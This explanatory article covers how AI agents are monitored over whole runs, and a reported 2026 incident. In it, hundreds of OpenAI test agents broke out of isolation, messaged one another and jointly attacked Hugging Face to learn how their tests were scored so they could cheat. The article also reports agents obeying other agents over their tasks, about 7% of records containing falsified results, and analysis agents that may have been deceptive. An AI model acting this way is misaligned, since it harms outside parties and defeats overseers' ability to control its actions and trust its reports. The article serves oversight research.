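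Many safeguards judge one action at a time. OpenAI describes another case in which each step could look acceptable although the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved, so a reviewer had to ask what the steps would achieve together. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reads the whole run so far and can stop the session and alert the user. OpenAI then reran a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. But the company already knew about these kinds of failure, so the test is weak evidence that the monitor would catch new ones.

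Researchers are making a similar change in how they evaluate agents. Chen and colleagues find that a single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that studies increasingly examine the whole run. They also warn that the step-by-step signals used to train agents and to evaluate them may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. An agent could then learn behaviour that looks good to the reviewer only because it fits those assumptions.

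### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests on agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had authorised the attack, and agents that joined it recognised that it was outside their task. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they were mainly trying to learn how the test scored their work so that they could cheat. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way.

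OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents rarely gave up on such tasks, and that some took greater risks as they put in more effort. Most already had the correct answer but believed the test would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack could not improve their scores.

Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents, but in this case hundreds of agents worked towards a shared goal for days. Some agents also drifted from their own tasks and began to serve the group. One reasoned that an action was unauthorised but took it after another agent told it to. A few refused to take part.

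The incident supports judging whole runs, because an agent's search for help with a difficult task may look harmless until a reviewer sees where it is leading. But many individual actions were clearly not allowed. When OpenAI later applied its automatic action reviewer to some of the runs, it found that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The company also estimates that its current monitors, which read the agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight during the investigation.

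None of these monitors was running on the tests. The Axios article *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. The company says one of its teams noticed some of the activity in late May. A monitor is useful only if someone has the authority and time to act on its warnings. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also training agents to stop or ask for help when a task seems broken or impossible.

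Even a careful review of each run could miss part of such an incident, because the agents divided up the work and a single run might contain only a small piece of the attack. Supervisors would also have to compare runs, and they could not assume that agents working separately would fail independently.

The investigation shows that agents can produce far more than people have time to review. METR and Redwood Research had about 1,300 records of runs, many of them millions of tokens long, and the three investigators had six days at OpenAI. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours to read a record of two million tokens, and about 65 working years to read 1,300 records of that length.

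The investigators therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, which overlooked data and reported nonexistent differences between datasets. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. They often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and METR could not rule out that the analysis agents had been deceptive. METR still thinks the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without the analysis agents' help.

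Reviewers also need records that agents cannot change. About 7% of the records contained results that agents had deliberately falsified, though all the cases METR found involved small tests. In his summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the falsification mostly seemed meant to fool the automatic scorer and only rarely to deceive people.

One incident is not enough to estimate how often agents behave this way. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the tests, many tasks were impossible, and tens of thousands of agents started at about the same time. The main model was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. In a later test, OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when a model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and scaffold.

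METR did not investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that fully investigating such questions could take weeks or months.

The incident also does not show whether agents become more dangerous the longer they run. Agents that used a very large amount of reasoning played the main part, as the degradation hypothesis would predict. But even if an agent's chance of breaking a rule were the same every hour, it would be more likely to break one in a longer run. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would have to compare the hourly rate of first violations early and late in runs, among agents that had not yet broken a rule or joined the group.
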